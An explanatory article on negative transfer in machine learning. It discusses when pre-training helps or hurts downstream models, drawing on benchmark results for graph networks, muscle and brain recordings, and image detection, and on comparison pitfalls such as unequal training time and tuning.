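# Negative Transfer from Pre-training: When Pre-training Helps Some Downstream Models and Hurts Others

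## What does it mean for pre-training to hurt a model?

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network's architecture is its design apart from the values of the weights, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and what each layer computes. By default, training starts with small random weights, which is called random initialisation.

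Pre-training replaces that random start. Engineers first train the network on a large body of data, then turn to the task they want it for, called the downstream task, which usually has far fewer examples. Supervised pre-training uses data that people have labelled. In computer vision the standard choice is ImageNet, whose most used version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Self-supervised pre-training needs no labels because the answers come from the data itself. For example, the network might have to fill in a missing word or reconstruct a hidden stretch of a signal.

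The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes two simple ways to use a pre-trained network. Fine-tuning continues to train all the pre-trained weights on the downstream task. The other method freezes the weights and trains a small classifier, called a probe and usually linear, on the features the network outputs.

Pre-training usually helps. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) reports a typical result for classifying single cells. EfficientNet-B5, which scans an image with small local filters, rose from 88.0% accuracy with random initialisation to 91.4% with pre-training. ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others, rose from 87.8% to 90.5%. The pre-trained networks did better even though the randomly initialised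 ones had a longer training schedule.

Three scores recur in this literature. The simplest is accuracy, the share of examples that a model classifies correctly. ROC-AUC, which applies to yes-or-no tasks, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for chance by subtracting the accuracy expected by chance, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. For example, an accuracy of 80% where chance would give 50% becomes a kappa of 0.6.

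### Pre-training gain and negative transfer

The pre-training gain is the pre-trained model's score minus the score of a matched reference, which differs only in starting from random weights. Negative transfer is a gain below zero. For a fine-tuned model, the reference is the scratch baseline, which has the same architecture and is trained on the downstream task from random weights. For frozen features, the reference is a random-weight copy of the network, whose weights are never trained and whose features are read out by the same kind of probe. Comparing frozen features with a scratch baseline would mix the effect of pre-training with the effect of training the weights on the downstream task.

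The formal literature states the same idea in errors, which flips the sign. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, defined the negative transfer gap (NTG) for a learning algorithm A, source data S and downstream data T:

NTG = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

Here R is the expected error on the downstream task, and ∅ means that the same algorithm runs without source data. A positive gap means that the source data increased the error. Wang and colleagues intended the definition for methods that train on source and downstream data together. Jiang and colleagues applied it to pre-training, where the left-hand term is the error of the pre-trained and adapted model and the right-hand term is the error of a model trained from scratch. If the error is one minus the accuracy, the gap is the pre-training gain with its sign reversed, so a gain of +4 points is a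 gap of −4 points.

### Two questions with different answers

Whether pre-training improved an architecture is a separate question from whether the pre-trained model beats the best method without pre-training, though people often confuse the two. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an architecture scores 70 from scratch and 74 after pre-training, while a simple method without pre-training scores 76. Pre-training helped by 4 points, but the simple method is still the better choice for this task. If another architecture scores 80 from scratch and 78 after pre-training, it has suffered negative transfer but still beats the simple method.

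Wang and colleagues define negative transfer by comparing one fixed algorithm's performance with and without the source data. They rejected definitions based on the best possible algorithm. If negative transfer meant that the best possible algorithm with source data does worse than the best possible algorithm without it, it could never occur, because an algorithm can ignore the source data. If it meant that a particular algorithm with source data does worse than the best possible algorithm without it, a weak algorithm that ignores the source data would show negative transfer merely because a stronger algorithm exists. Nobody can measure the best possible algorithm's performance either.

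That settles what the term should mean, but for someone choosing a model, the other question is probably the one that matters.

The split in the invented numbers also appears in real benchmarks. In *EMG-FM-Bench*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted nine pre-trained models for time-varying signals to electromyography, the recording of electrical activity in muscles. They also trained each architecture from scratch with the same data splits and output layer. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over 19 classification datasets.

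| Model | From scratch | Pre-trained, fine-tuned | Pre-training gain | Pre-trained, frozen with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-S | 57.4 | 60.1 | +2.7 | 41.9 |
| MOMENT-B | 57.3 | 46.8 | −10.5 | 52.2 |
| BRANT | 20.8 | 22.8 | +2.0 | 18.2 |
| PatchTST | 30.7 | 30.1 | −0.6 | 20.2 |
| TimesFM | 31.6 | 37.9 | +6.3 | 29.4 |
| Chronos-2-S | 38.2 | 54.3 | +16.1 | 28.1 |
| Chronos-2-B | 40.4 | 56.5 | +16.1 | 29.4 |
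| Lag-Llama | 42.6 | 38.0 | −4.6 | 21.6 |
| UniTS | 37.9 | 40.2 | +2.3 | 26.2 |

Chronos-2-B gained 16 points from pre-training, as large a gain as any in the table, but MOMENT-S with random weights still scored slightly higher. Reporting only the gain would make Chronos-2-B look like the best choice, while ranking only the finished models would hide how much pre-training helped it.

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) made two separate comparisons on recordings of brain activity. The first compared 30 pre-trained models with 25 strong methods trained directly on the downstream tasks. The second compared pre-trained models with the same architectures trained from scratch. Pre-training did better in both, though it beat the strong methods on most tasks, but not all.

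### Where the term comes from

Psychologists described negative transfer before neural network researchers did. In *Architectures for Knowledge Transfer between Neural Networks*, McGarry (2001) adopts a scheme that the psychologist Ellis published in 1965 for human learners, in which an earlier task can help with a later one, hinder it or make no difference. The early network experiments fit that scheme well. In *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*, Bozinovski (2020) describes a small network that learned to tell the letters A and B apart in two teaching steps when it started blank, but needed eight after it had learned E and F.

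The harm there was lost time, since the network did eventually learn the letters. *Transfer Learning* (Torrey and Shavlik, 2009) lists three possible benefits of transfer: a higher score before any training on the new task, faster learning, and a higher final score. A model can gain on one and lose on another, so anyone claiming negative transfer has to specify which measure got worse. The pre-training gain in the table above refers to the final score.

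Early work also found losses in the final score. In *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, from the early 1990s, Pratt copied the weights of a trained network directly into a new one and tested the method on seven tasks, including vowel recognition and heart disease diagnosis. The copied networks ended up significantly worse than randomly initialised ones. Rescaling the copied weights according to how useful each was for the new task brought the final score back level with random initialisation.

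Most papers nevertheless trace the term to a short 2005 workshop paper, *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* by Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005). *A Survey on Negative Transfer* by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) also dates the first study of the problem to that year. But Pratt's results had already shown the phenomenon, and the phrase was already in the title of Lo and Kolluri (1994), *Suggestion for solving negative transfer problem in VLSI backpropagation neural networks*. Rosenstein and colleagues did provide a clean demonstration. They collected 3,966 decisions by 21 people about whether to accept a meeting invitation. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to predict one person's decisions from 2 to 32 of that person's examples, with or without another person's data. Adding data from a similar person improved the predictions, but adding data from a dissimilar person made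 them worse than using no extra data.

"Negative transfer" covers several different situations, not all of which involve a pre-trained network. In multi-task learning, it means that tasks learned together interfere with each other, as *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) points out. In continual learning, where tasks arrive one after another, it can also mean that learning a new task erases what the model learned before. With pre-training, the original data are typically unavailable by the time someone fine-tunes the model, so remedies that filter or reweight those data often can't be used.

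### What the surveys blame

Three factors come up repeatedly: how closely the tasks are related, how much labelled downstream data there is, and how the weights are adapted. Zhang and colleagues add the quality of the source and downstream data.

The evidence on relatedness is the most straightforward. Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on Amazon product photographs and SLR camera photographs, and tested it on the camera images. They then corrupted a growing share of the Amazon data with image noise and random labels. With labels on 10% of the camera training images, the negative transfer gap went from −28.4 points with clean Amazon data to +18.4 when the chance of corruption was 90%. The Amazon data went from helping the classifier a lot to hurting it a lot, and only their resemblance to the camera data had changed.

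The effect of the amount of labelled data is less clear. In the same experiment, with clean source data, the gap was −73.7 points when none of the camera images had labels, −1.5 when 30% had them and +4.6 when half did. More labels strengthen the model that ignores the source data, which leaves less for transfer to add. But Rosenstein and colleagues found that the harm faded as the target person's data grew, and Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of pre-training on brain recordings became larger and more consistent with more labelled data. These results don't really contradict one another, since the methods differ. Wang and colleagues trained on the source data throughout, whereas fine-tuning stops using the source data and can overwrite what the model learned from them. Still, it isn't safe to assume that more labelled data makes negative transfer more likely in other settings.

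The adaptation method can make a large difference. On the muscle recordings, Chronos-2-B scored 29.4 with frozen features and 56.5 after fine-tuning, while MOMENT-B fell from 52.2 to 46.8. Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, think many reported failures happen because researchers take settings designed for large downstream datasets that closely resemble the source and apply them to small, dissimilar ones.

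Architecture is missing from these lists. Jiang and colleagues discuss it at length, but as something that affects how much useful knowledge a network can store and pass on, not as a cause of negative transfer. The experiments behind the lists could hardly have revealed its effect. Wang and colleagues gave all their deep methods the same feature extractor for a fair comparison, and on every dataset except the one with handwritten digits, that network had already been pre-trained on ImageNet. Their definition still allows architecture to matter, because it defines negative transfer for a particular algorithm, and the network is part of the algorithm.

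The six gains and three losses in the muscle-recording table suggest that network design matters, but they can't prove it. Each model had its own pre-training, so a loss might come from the data or the pre-training task rather than the design. The two MOMENT models are the closest to a controlled comparison, since they belong to one family and differ mainly in size, and one gained while the other lost heavily.

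The sharper case is a sign reversal, in which the same pre-training raises one architecture's score on a downstream task and lowers another's. This has happened with graph neural networks, which process molecules and other structures made of linked parts. Task relatedness, the number of labels and data quality are the same for both architectures, and the fine-tuning procedure can be too. The difference must therefore come from how each architecture uses what it learns in pre-training, which the usual list of causes leaves out.

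## Can the same pre-training help one architecture and hurt another?

The same pre-training can help one architecture and hurt another. *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks* (Hu, Liu et al., 2019) tested four architectures with the same pre-training and downstream training. Averaged over eight chemistry datasets, pre-training raised the scores of three architectures and lowered the fourth's by 6.5 points.

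### Four graph networks, one pre-training

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are edges. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for every node. Each layer updates a node's vector using its neighbours' vectors. Hu and colleagues used five layers, so an atom's vector can reflect everything within five bonds of it. The network then averages the atoms' vectors into one vector for the molecule, and a linear classifier turns that vector into a prediction.

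The four architectures differ in how they combine the neighbours' vectors. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds them up:

new h(v) = ReLU( MLP( Σ h(u) + Σ e(u, v) ) )

Here h(u) is the vector of node u, e(u, v) is a vector describing the bond between u and v, and both sums run over v itself and its neighbours. MLP is a small neural network with one hidden layer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The graph convolutional network (GCN) uses a weighted sum in which the weights depend only on how many neighbours each node has. GraphSAGE, in the version tested here, takes a plain average. The graph attention network (GAT) takes a weighted average, calculating each neighbour's weight from the two nodes' vectors with learned attention parameters. It can therefore learn to give an oxygen atom more weight than a carbon atom.

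Pre-training for chemistry had two stages, the first of which used 2 million unlabelled molecules. The network was given the immediate surroundings of one atom and a ring of structure from further out in a molecule, and learned to predict whether both surrounded the same atom. In the second stage, it learned to predict the results of 1,310 kinds of laboratory test using 456,000 molecules. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on eight datasets of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a compound is toxic or can cross from the blood into the brain. The datasets ranged from 1,427 to 93,087 molecules, and the test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules.

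The biology experiment used the same plan on graphs of interacting proteins. The networks first learned to fill in hidden labels on the edges, then to predict 5,000 broad protein functions. For the downstream task, they trained on proteins from seven other species and then predicted 40 narrower functions for human proteins. The table gives the mean ROC-AUC in per cent over ten random seeds, with standard deviations for biology.

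| Architecture | Chemistry, scratch | Chemistry, pre-trained | Gain | Biology, scratch | Biology, pre-trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 67.0 | 74.2 | +7.2 | 64.8 ± 1.0 | 74.2 ± 1.5 | +9.4 |
| GCN | 68.9 | 72.2 | +3.3 | 63.2 ± 1.0 | 70.9 ± 1.7 | +7.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 68.3 | 70.3 | +2.0 | 65.7 ± 1.2 | 68.5 ± 1.5 | +2.8 |
| GAT | 66.8 | 60.3 | −6.5 | 68.2 ± 1.1 | 67.8 ± 3.6 | −0.4 |

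In biology, pre-training changed GAT's average score by −0.4, which is small beside the spread of 3.6 between runs, so the result is not evidence of harm. Pre-training seems to have done nothing for the average and made individual runs less predictable. The chemistry loss is different, as the gains on the separate datasets show.

| Dataset | Molecules | GIN | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
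| BBBP (entry into the brain) | 2,039 | +2.9 | +5.7 | −5.7 | −6.8 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 7,831 | +4.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 | −7.3 |
| ToxCast (toxicity) | 8,575 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +1.6 | −5.3 |
| SIDER (side effects) | 1,427 | +5.4 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −4.9 |
| ClinTox (failure in clinical trials) | 1,478 | +14.6 | −2.2 | +1.5 | −10.9 |
| MUV (virtual screening) | 93,087 | +9.5 | +6.2 | +5.7 | −1.2 |
| HIV (blocking the virus) | 41,127 | +4.6 | +2.5 | +1.8 | −10.4 |
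| BACE (enzyme binding) | 1,513 | +14.4 | +8.7 | +8.2 | −5.4 |

Pre-training lowered GAT's scores on all eight datasets. Some of those drops could be noise, since the scores of GAT trained from scratch varied between seeds by 6.4 points on BACE and 2.2 on MUV. But on the HIV dataset, GAT's score fell from 72.9 without pre-training to 62.5 with it, and each score had a spread of less than 2 points. On ClinTox, the pre-trained GAT scored 47.6, slightly worse than random guessing.

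Pre-training also hurt GraphSAGE on BBBP, lowering its score by 5.7 points while raising GCN's by the same amount. The spread between seeds was about 2 points or less for GraphSAGE and at most 3 for GCN. Averaging over datasets can therefore hide cases where pre-training helps one architecture and hurts another, although it can also reveal them.

Each pre-trained network differs from its scratch baseline only in its starting weights, so the comparison is close to matched for each architecture. In chemistry, the GIN and GAT baselines scored within 0.2 points of each other, so baseline score alone can't explain why pre-training raised one architecture's score and lowered the other's.

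The choice of pre-training recipe favours GIN, because Hu and colleagues compared nine recipes on GIN and then gave the other architectures the one that had worked best in each field. A different recipe might have suited GAT better. They also used the same depth and vector size for all four networks. Pre-training on the laboratory results alone, without the first stage, made even GIN worse on two of the eight chemistry datasets and 13 of the 40 protein functions. The experiment shows that one recipe can help one architecture and hurt another, but it doesn't show that GAT can never benefit from pre-training. Some of the loss might also come from details of the set-up, such as statistics that normalisation layers carry over from the pre-training data.

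### Expressive power or overwriting?

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to expressive power, meaning how many different graphs an architecture can distinguish. Suppose one atom has one carbon and one oxygen neighbour, and another has two of each. Averaging the neighbours gives the same result for both atoms, but summing them gives a result twice as large for the second. GIN uses sums, so it can distinguish graphs that an averaging network cannot.

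That flexibility is a disadvantage when labels are scarce, because a flexible network can fit accidental features of a small training set. Without pre-training, GIN did slightly worse than GCN and GraphSAGE on the chemistry datasets. On this explanation, pre-training steers the weights towards patterns that hold across many molecules, which makes the extra flexibility an advantage. Less expressive architectures have less to gain, and Hu and colleagues conclude that pre-training can even hurt them.

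Expressive power explains GIN's large gain better than GAT's loss. GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT are all less expressive than GIN, yet GCN and GraphSAGE gained on average. GAT isn't obviously the least expressive of the three either, since with equal attention weights it computes a plain average, much as GraphSAGE does. A more basic problem is that the pre-trained GAT and the GAT trained from scratch share an architecture, so they can represent exactly the same functions. Limited expressive power could explain why pre-training adds little, but not why the fine-tuned GAT ended 6.5 points below the one trained from scratch.

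In *GSTBench*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, based on how far the weights move during fine-tuning. They tried five kinds of self-supervised pre-training on a two-layer GCN and a two-layer GAT, using a citation network of about 100 million papers, and fine-tuned the resulting models to predict missing links in smaller graphs. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by each true link's rank among false candidates, so a link ranked first earns 1 and a link ranked second earns 1/2. The table covers the five graphs that most resemble the pre-training data, four citation networks and a set of linked Wikipedia articles.

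| Pre-training | What the network learns to do | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scratch) | | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| GraphMAE | Reconstruct hidden node features | 0.749 | 0.722 |
| Link prediction | Predict whether two nodes have a link | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| GRACE | Match two altered copies of the same node | 0.719 | 0.721 |
| DGI | Match nodes with a summary of the whole graph | 0.719 | 0.721 |
| VGAE | Rebuild the links from the node vectors | 0.691 | 0.709 |

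On average, GCN gained almost 0.03 from GraphMAE pre-training and GAT gained nothing. This is not negative transfer for GAT, but on some individual graphs the two networks' scores moved in opposite directions. With GraphMAE, GCN rose from 0.710 to 0.716 on PubMed, a citation network, while GAT fell from 0.677 to 0.673. On the Wikipedia graph, GCN rose by 0.002 while GAT fell by 0.003. The widest split was on Cora, a small citation network, where pre-training on link prediction took GCN from 0.525 to 0.574 and GAT from 0.549 to 0.543. GAT's loss on Cora is slightly larger than the variation between its three runs, but much smaller than GCN's gain.

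To find out why GAT benefited less, Song and colleagues measured how far both networks' weights moved from their pre-trained values during fine-tuning, and how closely the node vectors still resembled those from the pre-trained network. GAT's weights moved further and its vectors changed more. Song and colleagues suggest that the flexible attention mechanism may let fine-tuning overwrite useful pre-trained knowledge.

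The scores in the table fit that idea in a way that Song and colleagues don't discuss. If fine-tuning erases much of what the network learned in pre-training, harmful pre-training should also have less effect. VGAE pre-training lowered GCN's score by 2.9 points and GAT's by only 1.3. Across all five methods, GCN's score ranged from 0.691 to 0.749, while GAT's stayed between 0.709 and 0.722.

Results with frozen features are consistent with this. When Song and colleagues froze the networks and trained a linear probe to classify nodes on the same five graphs, GAT's accuracy was 71.1% with random weights and 72.8% after GraphMAE pre-training. GAT had learned something useful in pre-training, and freezing the weights kept it from being overwritten. However, this was a different downstream task, so it can't show that GAT had the same knowledge and lost it in the link experiment.

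Weight drift alone is weak evidence, because weights may move far either when fine-tuning pulls them away from a good starting point or when it has to correct a poor one. To tell these apart, one would need to keep GAT's weights close to their pre-trained values and check whether the score improves. Song and colleagues report no such test.

Overwriting also doesn't explain the size of the effect in chemistry. A network that has lost all its pre-trained knowledge should perform about as well as one trained from scratch. GAT's results on links, and perhaps on protein functions, fit that pattern. In chemistry, however, GAT ended well below its scratch baseline on several datasets, so pre-training must have left something behind that fine-tuning failed to remove. The two studies used different depths, pre-training and tasks, and their results probably reflect two separate problems with the same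 architecture.

The probe experiments also show how easily a reversal can appear by chance. On Cora, pre-training on link prediction raised the frozen GCN's accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered GAT's by 2.2. On Citeseer, another citation network, pre-training with DGI lowered GCN's accuracy by 1.7 points and raised GAT's by 1.1. All four changes are about as large as the variation between the five random choices of training examples, and opposite signs are weak evidence of a reversal unless both changes exceed that variation.

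### Muscle recordings

Outside graphs, the widest comparison is the muscle-signal benchmark by Wu and colleagues, which covers nine models and 19 datasets. The average effect of pre-training ranged from a gain of about 16 points for both Chronos-2 models to a loss of 10.5 points for MOMENT-B. The pre-trained version did better in 106 of the 171 combinations of model and dataset, and the average gain over all 171 was 3.3 points.

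This is weaker evidence about architecture than the graph study, because each model had different pre-training. Chronos-2 learned to forecast a mixture of synthetic and real time series, MOMENT learned to reconstruct hidden stretches of public time series, and BRANT learned from about a terabyte of recordings made inside the skull.

The reversals are also less regular than the averages suggest. The next table shows accuracy on two hand-gesture datasets, which include the largest loss and the largest gain in the benchmark.

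| Model | NinaPro DB7, scratch | Pre-trained | Gain | 3DC, scratch | Pre-trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-S | 62.4 | 66.4 | +4.0 | 59.0 | 56.4 | −2.6 |
| MOMENT-B | 67.1 | 40.5 | −26.6 | 59.3 | 63.7 | +4.4 |
| Chronos-2-S | 13.5 | 60.4 | +46.9 | 39.6 | 54.2 | +14.6 |
| Chronos-2-B | 18.7 | 55.7 | +37.0 | 38.8 | 59.0 | +20.2 |
| Lag-Llama | 44.3 | 5.8 | −38.5 | 28.2 | 83.9 | +55.7 |

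Lag-Llama has a negative average gain, yet pre-training nearly tripled its accuracy on 3DC. Pre-training helps each of the two MOMENT models on one dataset and hurts it on the other, and the dataset where it helps is different for each model. These losses therefore don't come from a fixed property of the architecture, even across tasks as similar as two sets of hand gestures.

Lag-Llama's average drop from pre-training comes almost entirely from failed training runs on five NinaPro datasets. The failures show up in a second score, macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies each class. When there are many classes, a model that gives nearly the same answer every time scores close to zero. On these five datasets, the pre-trained Lag-Llama had a macro-F1 of 1.2% or less, while the same network trained from scratch reached between 6% and 44%. The five datasets account for about 79 of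 the 87 points in its net drop, and the average change over the other 14 is about half a point.

One likely reason is the training recipe. Wu and colleagues used a single learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, for fine-tuning and scratch training in all nine models. They chose this to compare the models under identical conditions, not to find the best score each could reach. The frozen Lag-Llama did just as poorly on the five datasets, so fine-tuning seems to have started from features that were useless there and hardly improved on them. A higher learning rate or a longer run might have helped, but the benchmark results aren't enough to tell.

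MOMENT-B's loss is broader. It did worse than its scratch baseline on 16 of the 19 datasets, while the smaller MOMENT-S did better than its own on 13. On 11 datasets, MOMENT-S gained and MOMENT-B lost. The two sizes of Chronos-2 gained almost equally, though, and two model families are too few to show how size affects transfer.

Accuracy on frozen features is also a poor way to choose a model for fine-tuning. MOMENT-B had the best average frozen score of all nine models, yet it was the only one whose average fell with fine-tuning. Averaged over the benchmark, models ranked similarly by frozen and fine-tuned score, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. But on 18 of the 19 individual datasets, the model with the highest frozen accuracy was not the best after fine-tuning. Frozen scores can separate strong models from weak ones in general, but someone using them to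 choose a model for one particular dataset would usually have picked the wrong one.

### Brain recordings

Results for brain recordings are less extreme. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) uses five datasets to compare six pre-trained electroencephalography (EEG) models with the same architectures trained from scratch. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class so that common classes don't dominate.

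| Model | From scratch | Pre-trained, fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroRVQ | 0.609 | 0.796 | +0.187 |
| REVE | 0.680 | 0.788 | +0.108 |
| CBraMod | 0.730 | 0.742 | +0.012 |
| LaBraM | 0.580 | 0.726 | +0.146 |
| BrainOmni | 0.475 | 0.715 | +0.240 |
| BIOT | 0.548 | 0.540 | −0.008 |

BIOT is the only model with a negative gain, but it is a poor example of negative transfer because it barely learned. On two of the five tasks, each with two classes, it scored 0.50 with and without pre-training, the same as guessing. Širca and colleagues left it out of their later analyses for this reason. Its only sizeable drop, from 0.793 to 0.753, was in telling whether a person's eyes were open or closed, where the fine-tuned scores varied by 0.065 between groups of test subjects.

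CBraMod is arguably the more informative case because its small average gain comes from one task, movement classification, where pre-training raised its score from 0.506 to 0.594. On the other four tasks, the change ranged from −0.016 to +0.001. Without the movement task, pre-training would have appeared to hurt CBraMod slightly.

Unlike Wu and colleagues, Širca and colleagues trained each model with the settings its developers recommend. Pre-training is probably less likely to hurt under these settings, since the developers chose them for fine-tuning the pre-trained weights. But they can also handicap the scratch baseline, which had to follow the same schedule of at most 20 passes through the data. BrainOmni trained from scratch scored exactly at chance on four of the five tasks, so most of its 0.240 gain from pre-training comes from a baseline that failed to train. Recommended settings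 can therefore make pre-training look better than it is, while settings shared across models can make it look harmful.

### Images

The architectures in the graph study are fairly similar, but pre-training can also help two that differ much more. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, EfficientNet-B5 and ViT-B/16 both gained about 3 points, although they process images in quite different ways. The standard deviation across three seeds was at most half a point, so both gains are real. The two networks also scored within 0.2 points of each other when trained from scratch. With pre-training, even the much smaller EfficientNet-B0 reached 90.0%, compared with 88.0% for EfficientNet-B5 trained from scratch. Results from two architectures on one dataset can't rule out reversals in image classification, but they show that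 a large difference in design isn't enough to cause one.

*From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) compares a convolutional network, ResNet50, with a small vision transformer after pre-training on natural photographs (ImageNet) or on one of several kinds of medical scan. Medical pre-training sometimes gave worse results than ImageNet pre-training when the type of scan didn't match the downstream task. This is evidence about choosing pre-training data, but it doesn't show negative transfer, because both pre-trained models could still be better than one trained from scratch.

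Object detection, in which a model finds and outlines the objects in a photograph, raises the same difficulty. A detector consists of a backbone, the general-purpose network that engineers can pre-train, and further parts that propose and label the outlines. Most backbones had been hierarchical, producing feature maps at several resolutions to handle both large and small objects. Li, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection*, instead used a plain vision transformer, which works at a single resolution. They pre-trained it on ImageNet without labels as a masked autoencoder, by hiding parts of each image and training the network to reconstruct them.

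With this pre-training, the plain backbone could beat hierarchical backbones pre-trained on ImageNet's labels, and its advantage grew with model size. Plain and hierarchical networks may need different pre-training, but this comparison doesn't establish that because it changes both the backbone and the pre-training method. Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of the result may be due to the masked autoencoder.

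Their experiments also show how much the rest of the model matters. With the same pre-trained ViT-B backbone, a detector that used only the single-resolution output scored 47.8 out of 100 on average precision, a standard detection measure. Adding a simple set of layers that rescale this output to four resolutions raised the score to 51.2. This 3.4-point gain is as large as the one pre-training gave EfficientNet-B5 on single cells. A poor match between a backbone and the parts attached to it could therefore be mistaken for a failure of pre-training, unless the baseline trained from scratch has the same parts.

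## Is the loss real, or an unfair comparison?

A problem with either of the two scores used to calculate a pre-training gain can create a false loss or hide a real one. The simplest check is how long each network trained.

### Training time

A network with random weights has to learn everything from the downstream data, so it usually needs more training steps than a pre-trained network. If both train only as long as suits the pre-trained network, the randomly initialized one stops too early.

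He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, measured how much this matters in object detection. They trained a standard detector, Mask R-CNN, on about 118,000 labelled photographs from the COCO dataset. Its backbone, a convolutional network (ResNet-50 or the deeper ResNet-101), started from either ImageNet weights or random ones. They scored the detectors by average precision, out of 100.

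| Backbone and start | 180,000 steps | 270,000 | 360,000 | 450,000 | 540,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, scratch | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| Gain | +3.5 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| ResNet-101, scratch | 38.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-101, pre-trained | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| Gain | +3.6 | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

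At 180,000 steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, pre-training seems to add 3.5 points. By 540,000 steps the gain is gone, so pre-training mainly sped up training. The final differences are too small to call negative transfer, and He and colleagues claim only that the networks trained from scratch are no worse.

He and colleagues argue that the comparison is fairer when the scratch baseline gets three times as many steps, because the pre-trained model has already seen many more images. ImageNet pre-training goes through 1.28 million images about 100 times, which is about 128 million image views before fine-tuning starts. The longest scratch run used about 8.5 million. The totals are closer when counted in pixels, because detectors work on much larger images.

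Training longer from scratch doesn't always close the gap with a pre-trained model. Shahriar (2026), in *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, trained EfficientNet-B0 from scratch for up to 20 passes through the data and, in a separate run, for up to 100. The longer runs took about five times as long, and the gain from pre-training fell from 5.4 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, from 14.9 to 10.1 on CIFAR-100 and from 20.7 to 17.5 on Tiny ImageNet. These are sets of small photographs with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

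Shahriar's training sets were smaller than COCO, with 45,000 or 90,000 images, and each image had one labelled object, while a COCO photograph has about seven. Tiny ImageNet is also a poor test of transfer because its images and classes come from ImageNet. Shahriar ran each setting once and used the same training recipe for all of them. A better recipe might have narrowed the gaps further, but it seems unlikely to have closed a gap of 17 points.

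Pre-trained networks can also train for too long. In the table above, the pre-trained ResNet-101 peaked at 42.3 and then fell slightly, while the one trained from scratch kept improving. Training both networks on the same long schedule could therefore create a small loss from pre-training, although a short schedule can hide one.

### Unequal tuning

The same problem arises with every other setting, such as the learning rate. Settings chosen for one network can handicap the other.

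Li, Xie and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* by tuning each starting point separately. They tried at least nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, and widened the search if the best combination lay at the edge of the grid. In this search they gave the scratch baseline 100 passes through the data and the pre-trained networks 25. They then picked the best final schedule for each. The table shows average precision on COCO for two sizes of vision transformer.

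| Start | ViT-B | Gain | ViT-L | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (scratch) | 48.9 | | 50.7 | |
| Supervised ImageNet | 47.9 | −1.0 | 49.3 | −1.4 |
| MoCo v3 (matching altered copies of an image) | 47.9 | −1.0 | 49.3 | −1.4 |
| BEiT (predicting codes for hidden patches) | 49.8 | +0.9 | 53.3 | +2.6 |
| MAE (reconstructing hidden patches) | 50.3 | +1.4 | 53.3 | +2.6 |

This is one of the better-controlled cases of negative transfer. Two kinds of pre-training left the detector worse than random weights at both model sizes, and two others improved it. The pattern was the same for outlining objects. Li and colleagues chose the range of settings to search using a network pre-trained with MoCo v3. That should have favored MoCo v3 if it favored any method, yet MoCo v3 still did worse than random weights.

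The researchers took shortcuts in tuning. They searched for the learning rate only on the smaller network and reused it for the larger one. They also tuned on the same images used for the final scores, which they argue does little harm with so few settings. BEiT also used a component trained on about 250 million other images, so its gain doesn't come from ImageNet alone.

Unequal tuning sometimes makes a finding stronger. He and colleagues kept the detector settings that earlier researchers had optimised for fine-tuning, changing only the normalisation and the length of training. The network trained from scratch caught up despite this disadvantage. But when they cut the COCO training set to a tenth, the pre-trained network needed new settings to avoid overfitting, or fitting accidents of the small training set. Under the old settings, pre-training would have looked worse than it was.

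The settings used for pre-training can determine whether it helps or hurts. Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026), in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, pre-trained graph networks with eight self-supervised methods and compared them with copies that had random weights. One method, BGRL, trains a network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. Under a recipe shared by all eight methods, BGRL lowered a GCN's accuracy by 0.6 points on ogbn-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 scientific papers. With the recipe from the original BGRL paper, which uses a deeper network and far more training steps, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 71.3%.

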